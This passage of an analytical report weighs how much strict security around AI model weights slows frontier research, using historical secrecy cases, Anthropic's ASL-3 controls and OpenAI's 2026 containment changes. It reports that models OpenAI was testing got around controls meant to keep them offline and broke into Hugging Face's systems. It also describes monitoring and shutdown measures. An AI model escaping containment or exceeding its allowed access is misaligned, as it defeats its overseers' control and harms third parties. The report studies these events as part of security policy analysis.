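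The halt also led the laboratory to destroy about 15,000 classified disks and other removable media by March 2005, and to move the remaining 20,000 to 20 central vaults run by a small number of specialists. Apparently, more than 40% of its copies were unnecessary. Following RAND's advice to keep weights in a few managed places might similarly cause little disruption for copies that nobody uses, but researchers would lose time if they had to queue for the rest.

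GAO recommended that laboratories record the hours they spend on any future halt under separate accounting codes. An AI company could do the same with the hours its researchers spend waiting for approvals. This would take little effort, and after a few months the company would know much more about its slowdown than Los Alamos knew about its halt.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. It withheld their patents and gave them no right of appeal. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affects innovation.

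Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross, an economist at Duke University, couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. That comparison would make secrecy look good for innovation, because secret patents later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. The government lifted almost all the secrecy orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than one from 1945. Secrecy delayed patents on applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, doubling the usual wait, but had no clear effect on the timing of those from 1945.

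Later inventors built less on the inventions that had been secret for longest. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that secret patents from 1945 received 15% more citations than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. The figure comes from an earlier version of Gross's study. Gross attributes the gap to follow-on inventions that nobody made. Patent examiners supplied most of the citations, so the citations show which inventions were closely related, not who learned from whom.

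Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those with no government research contracts. These companies had lost the exclusive right to their inventions and often the chance to sell them.

To check whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

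The citations show what happened to invention outside the organisation that held the secret, and the patent and catalogue results show what happened when a company couldn't profit from its own work. Neither measures how quickly people worked inside a secure organisation. The Manhattan Project's patents would have come closest, but Gross excluded them because most stayed secret long after 1945.

The study therefore has little bearing on weight security. Outsiders never had a frontier company's weights, and the company can keep using and selling a model whose weights it protects. The citation result is more relevant to a company that compartmentalises its research, because each team would miss results it might have built on. A 13% loss of follow-on work would be serious, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentage among teams inside one company as among inventors across a country.

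How officials handled the orders may be a better guide for AI companies. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would release it early, a process that took two to six months. One official at the time said the "natural tendency" was to play it safe. In one agency's records, only 311 of 4,837 orders were marked as lifted individually.

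An AI company's security team would face similar incentives. People would blame it for a leak but probably not for a slow month of research, so restrictions could easily pile up. Congress dealt with this problem in 1951 by making secrecy orders expire after a year unless an agency renewed them. A company could put the same time limit on its rules for experiments.

Despite its drawbacks, wartime secrecy seems to have worked. New terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in print until the war ended.

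### What carries over to AI

The four cases differ from AI research, and from each other, in ways that affect how much a delay matters:

| Case | Typical research cycle | Need for outside tools or information | People with access | Could money buy back the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | Weeks or months | High, especially for samples | More than 13,000 by the end of 2012 | Partly, at a high price |
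| Manhattan Project | Months, often tied to construction | Low, once industry had joined | Very many, most of whom knew little | Largely, by trying several methods at once |
| Los Alamos in 2004 | Months or years for weapons work | Fairly low | Thousands of staff, with varying access | Partly, though managers also cut spare time |
| Secret patents | Years | High, because inventors built on published work | The inventor, the company and officials | Rarely, without a government customer |
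| Frontier AI research | Hours or days, and minutes for AI agents | High for software, lower for AI tools | Perhaps 1,000 across the leading companies, and fewer later | Partly, if chips are available |

The most important difference between these fields and AI is the length of the research cycle. A two-day wait for approval before each study would reduce the number of three-month animal studies a biologist could complete one after another by about 2%. The same wait would reduce the number of three-day AI experiments by 40%. So even if another field coped well with approvals, AI researchers might not. However, software can approve a routine AI experiment in minutes, whereas a virus sample from Germany still has to be shipped.

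AI researchers can also get outside materials more easily. Once a security team has approved a software package, everyone on an isolated network can use a copy, but biologists have to ship and record each new sample. The pathogen laws seem to have hurt international collaboration in particular. American researchers published less with foreign colleagues on anthrax, though not on Ebola. A company that did all its secure work in one country wouldn't have this problem, but it might have to exclude some of its foreign staff.

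AI companies should have an easier time than the American pathogen programme because they have fewer people and sites. At the end of 2012, the programme covered more than 400 facilities, each with its own security plan, inspections and paperwork. Berger and colleagues suggest moving such work from scientists to a central office, provided the institution pays for enough staff. A large AI company could do this more easily than a university department, and its researchers would immediately notice the lighter workload.

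AI companies also have far more money than a university laboratory, but it might not be enough to offset the efficiency lost to strict security. If a company that spends $10 billion a year on research lost as much efficiency as Ebola research did, after the *Klebsiella* adjustment, it would need to spend about $5 billion more to get the same output. If it lost as much as anthrax research did, it would need about $27 billion more. A frontier company could conceivably afford the first sum, but the second would probably make strict security unaffordable. Both figures are probably too high, because the study probably overstates the effect of security.

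Extra money also can't prevent every delay. It paid for more teams to study anthrax and Ebola, but it didn't get Hensley's sample out of Germany any sooner. An AI company would have the same problem whenever one result determined the next experiment.

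## What AI developers' own experience shows

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened security since early 2025 while continuing to train frontier models. In short public accounts of how this affected research, Anthropic reported almost no loss of speed from one group of controls in 2025, while OpenAI reported serious delays in 2026. But the two companies had made very different changes, and neither account includes a measurement of any slowdown.

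### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, though it hadn't established that the model needed the protections.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Every change to sensitive code needs a digital signature, and some changes also need extra reviews.

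Anthropic also introduced a limit on data leaving its systems, which it called preliminary. It expected to lower the limit over time, until a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set the limit, the company had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made attacks easier to detect. Anthropic described this as preparation for possibly moving the weights to an isolated network one day.

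Anthropic commented on speed only when describing its changes to code review, which it said it made "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It used Claude to help review routine changes, especially small updates to code that someone had already approved. This supports the idea that automated review can remove much of the wait. But Anthropic gave no figures, and it made no similar claim about the approvals for weight access or the output limit, which would probably bother researchers more.

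The controls were also new and incomplete. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so at least some work was still exempt from the rules. A researcher with an exception wouldn't lose much time, so even without new rules, the slowdown could grow as the company closes the exceptions and lowers the output limit.

### The exception for insiders

Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to meet about a week before activating it, by amending the footnote about insiders. Its list of changes calls this a "minor revision". The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under the new wording, the standard no longer requires the company to stop any "sophisticated" insider, which means anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. Insiders who can do neither are "basic".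 A researcher who only occasionally needs brief access to the weights is therefore "sophisticated", whatever their hacking skills.

Critics objected to Anthropic lowering a requirement just before it had to meet it, and some suspected that it couldn't have met the old one. They also pointed out that outsiders don't know how many employees can request access. If many can, the standard doesn't cover many of the people best placed to steal the weights. A hacker who takes over one of their computers may get the same access, but would still have to deceive the second person who approves the request.

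The exception, which critics oppose on safety grounds, also limits what Anthropic's experience can show about speed. Stopping people who use the weights for their work from stealing them is one of the hardest parts of weight security to reconcile with fast research. Anthropic could activate ASL-3 without showing that it could prevent such theft, so a small slowdown in 2025 would be weak evidence of how the stricter rules in RAND's SL3 would affect research speed.

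Anthropic has even less experience with security against states. GovAI notes that the company now commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do, once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. SL4 is still only a recommendation it makes to the whole industry. The version of its policy in force since 8 July 2026 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

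The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed Anthropic's recommendation, which covers protection against insiders, including the chief executive. But he thought Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to do what it says everyone should have to do.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first big tightening of security was mainly meant to protect secrets. According to press reports in July 2025, the company let only approved staff discuss certain projects, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and blocked unapproved internet connections. It had reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek released a competing model that January.

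The changes in 2026 were more drastic. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's own policy committed it to pausing development at that point.

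OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution "fairly quickly", then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On 18 August, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

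OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training gained limited internet access. In late October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI set out the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary from 日本時事新聞, describes three layers of isolation around each training job and a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The stop is built into the shared infrastructure, so researchers don't have to add it to their own programs.

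OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain its own models rather than to prevent weight theft. The two aims overlap, since a network that a model can't escape is also harder to steal weights from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "further controlling access to model weights" among the changes. But unlike containment, which limits what the model can reach, weight security also restricts what researchers can do.

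OpenAI's system is also much looser than the isolated network in the SL5 draft. Once a model passes a safety review, staff can use it outside the isolated environment, where it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Researchers can still get help from a connected AI assistant. OpenAI's experience may offer some evidence of how much isolating training slows research, but it offers very little evidence of how much working in a sealed room or waiting for two people to approve an experiment would slow it.

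### What OpenAI says it lost

OpenAI acknowledged the lost time more openly than Anthropic had, writing that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. It didn't say how many weeks of progress it lost overall.

OpenAI had some reason to emphasise the sacrifice, because it wanted to show that it took an embarrassing incident seriously. But the pauses were real, and Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. This weakens the claim that a company in a close race can never accept a delay that its competitors don't share. However, a few weeks' delay after an emergency is much easier to accept than slower research every month.

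The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all of OpenAI's research had stopped for that time, the loss would have equaled a 7% slowdown over a year. The real loss was probably less, because smaller training runs and other research continued during the first pause. But some jobs were delayed much longer than the official pauses, and the staff who rebuilt the systems weren't doing their usual work.

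Most of this disruption was probably a one-time effect of building the protection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that frontier training resumed in October with stronger defences, so at least the complete stop was temporary.

Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour continually uses computing power. OpenAI has published an estimate that its automated monitoring systems use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they monitor, although this varies a lot between jobs. With a fixed number of chips, a job consisting entirely of monitored activity would get about 17% less done.

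The effect on overall progress would be smaller. If half of OpenAI's research computing power went to activity that it now monitors but didn't before, the monitoring would leave about 9% less computing power for research. By the simple formula used earlier, progress would slow by about 5% if labour and computing power matter equally, or 6% if computing power matters more (*a* = 0.3). This is the closest thing to a published figure for a continuing loss, but it is based on monitoring models for misbehaviour. Protecting weights from theft might need less of this monitoring and more checks on people.

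Some new rules could also cause short interruptions:

- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the job. Frequent false alarms at night could waste a lot of chip time.
- If the central stopping system fails, the models doing frontier research stop too. A four-hour failure every month would waste only about 0.5% of running time, but it would interrupt everyone at once.
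- Models in training can't use the live web. A team that wants to teach a model to do online research presumably has to build a realistic offline copy first.

OpenAI may also add another approval. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This might not delay research much, because it would apply to whole runs rather than to each small experiment. A two-day review before a six-week run would add about 5% to the total time.

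The money OpenAI spent on the incident seems small by comparison. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. This estimate excludes the engineers' time and the new systems, so it doesn't show whether the delay cost more than the security work, but it is consistent with Brundage's view that delay costs more.

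### Other developers

Google DeepMind has taken a position similar to Anthropic's. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no help from people. But the company describes these as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

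Google also had a reputation for strong security long before it built frontier models. If that reputation is deserved, DeepMind's continued place near the frontier is weak evidence that fairly strong security and fast research can coexist. Even so, Google might not be able to stop a determined insider. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 confidential documents about chip design.

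Written policies can't show how much security slows research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. This comparison helps readers judge what companies have promised, but they would need records from the researchers to learn how keeping those promises affected research.

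Some developers publish their weights. Meta did this with its Llama models, and several Chinese companies do it with their best models. These developers may guard a model before its release, but afterwards they have no reason to limit their own researchers' access to weights that anyone can download. In principle, comparing them with more secretive companies could show how much weight security slows research.

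Comparing the leading American companies with open-weight developers doesn't isolate the effect of security, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. If security slowed the leading companies badly, open-weight models should be catching up, and AISI did find a smaller gap in hacking skills in July 2026 than through most of 2025. But distillation could explain that just as well, and the two groups also have very different numbers of chips.

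### Why release dates don't settle the question

Anthropic didn't visibly slow down after its ASL-3 controls took effect in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within the next nine months, and METR concluded in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The controls are therefore unlikely to have severely slowed the company's research, but a slowdown of 10% or 20% could easily have gone unnoticed.

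Suppose Anthropic's models improved twice as fast as before with the controls, but would have improved 2.4 times as fast without them. The controls would then have slowed progress by 17%, enough to matter to a company in a close race. But both figures are well within METR's uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so nobody could detect the slowdown from the overall pace of progress.

The controls also arrived gradually, while Anthropic was buying more chips and handing more of its work to Claude. Companies tighten security when their models become more capable, and more capable models also speed up research, so even a control that wasted a lot of time would tend to appear just as progress was accelerating.

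OpenAI's changes are more sudden, which should make their effects easier to see, but they are also very recent. A model that comes out a month after a pause mostly reflects earlier work. By the time the delayed research reaches customers, the company will probably have changed its training methods, its chips and its AI assistants again.

Companies also choose release dates partly for business reasons. A company that had lost a month of research could hide the loss by releasing a slightly weaker model on time or by shortening its safety tests. Benchmark scores would reveal the weaker model but not the shorter tests.

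### How to measure the slowdown

A company planning stricter controls could measure how much they slow research by applying them to its research teams in random order. With 24 teams, it could spend a month recording how they work under the old rules, then move four teams a month to the new rules over the next six months. In most months, some teams would be under the new rules and others under the old ones. All of them would have similar AI assistants and access to chips, so the company could separate the effect of the controls from the general acceleration of research.

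The order should be random because managers would probably start with the teams that expected the least trouble, making the controls look less disruptive than they were. OpenAI's 2026 migration came close to this design by moving jobs to the secure systems in stages. But it moved safety and alignment work first, so any difference between early and late movers could partly reflect the kind of research they did. If OpenAI kept good records, it could still compare how quickly each job ran before and after the move.

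Software could collect most of the data. For each experiment, it would record when a researcher asked for approval, when the answer came, how long the chips sat idle, and when the result arrived. The company would also count completed research cycles. Since a team could raise its count by splitting one experiment into three, a few senior researchers should rate a sample of the results without knowing which rules the team was working under. Experiments run by AI agents need a separate count, because thousands of small agent experiments would otherwise obscure changes in how much people got done.

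A small slowdown would be hard to detect even in a well-run trial. Suppose a team's monthly output varies at random by about 30% around its usual level. A trial with 24 teams would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it could distinguish a 10% slowdown from a 50% one, but not from no slowdown. With 96 teams, the margin would fall to about eight points.

The waiting times would be much more precise, because the software measures them directly. If the controls added an average of half a day to a three-day cycle, the company would know within weeks. It could then use the output figures to check whether researchers had lost that time or had done other useful work while they waited.

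Teams share code and findings, so a team under the old rules might have to wait for one under the new rules, which would make the difference between them look too small. The company could reduce this problem by moving teams that work closely together to the new rules at the same time, although it would then have fewer independent groups to compare. People also need time to learn a new system, so the company should measure the slowdown in the first month after a move separately from the lasting slowdown.

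The company would also have to record every exception. If a manager let a team bypass the controls whenever it had a deadline, the trial would not show how much following the controls slows research.

A trial like this needn't make the company less secure. A large company would probably introduce the controls in stages anyway, and drawing lots only changes which teams get them first. If a few teams handle the most dangerous models, the company can apply the controls to them immediately and randomise the order for everyone else. It would then have no comparison for those teams, which may be the ones that strict security slows most.

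Publishing a result that outsiders trust would be harder than getting one. A high figure might help a company argue against regulation, and a low one might reassure customers, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt either. The company could announce its method and main measure before the trial starts, and let an outside evaluator check the logs. METR has examined confidential evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research. It could do the same here and publish only the percentage, without revealing how the security works.
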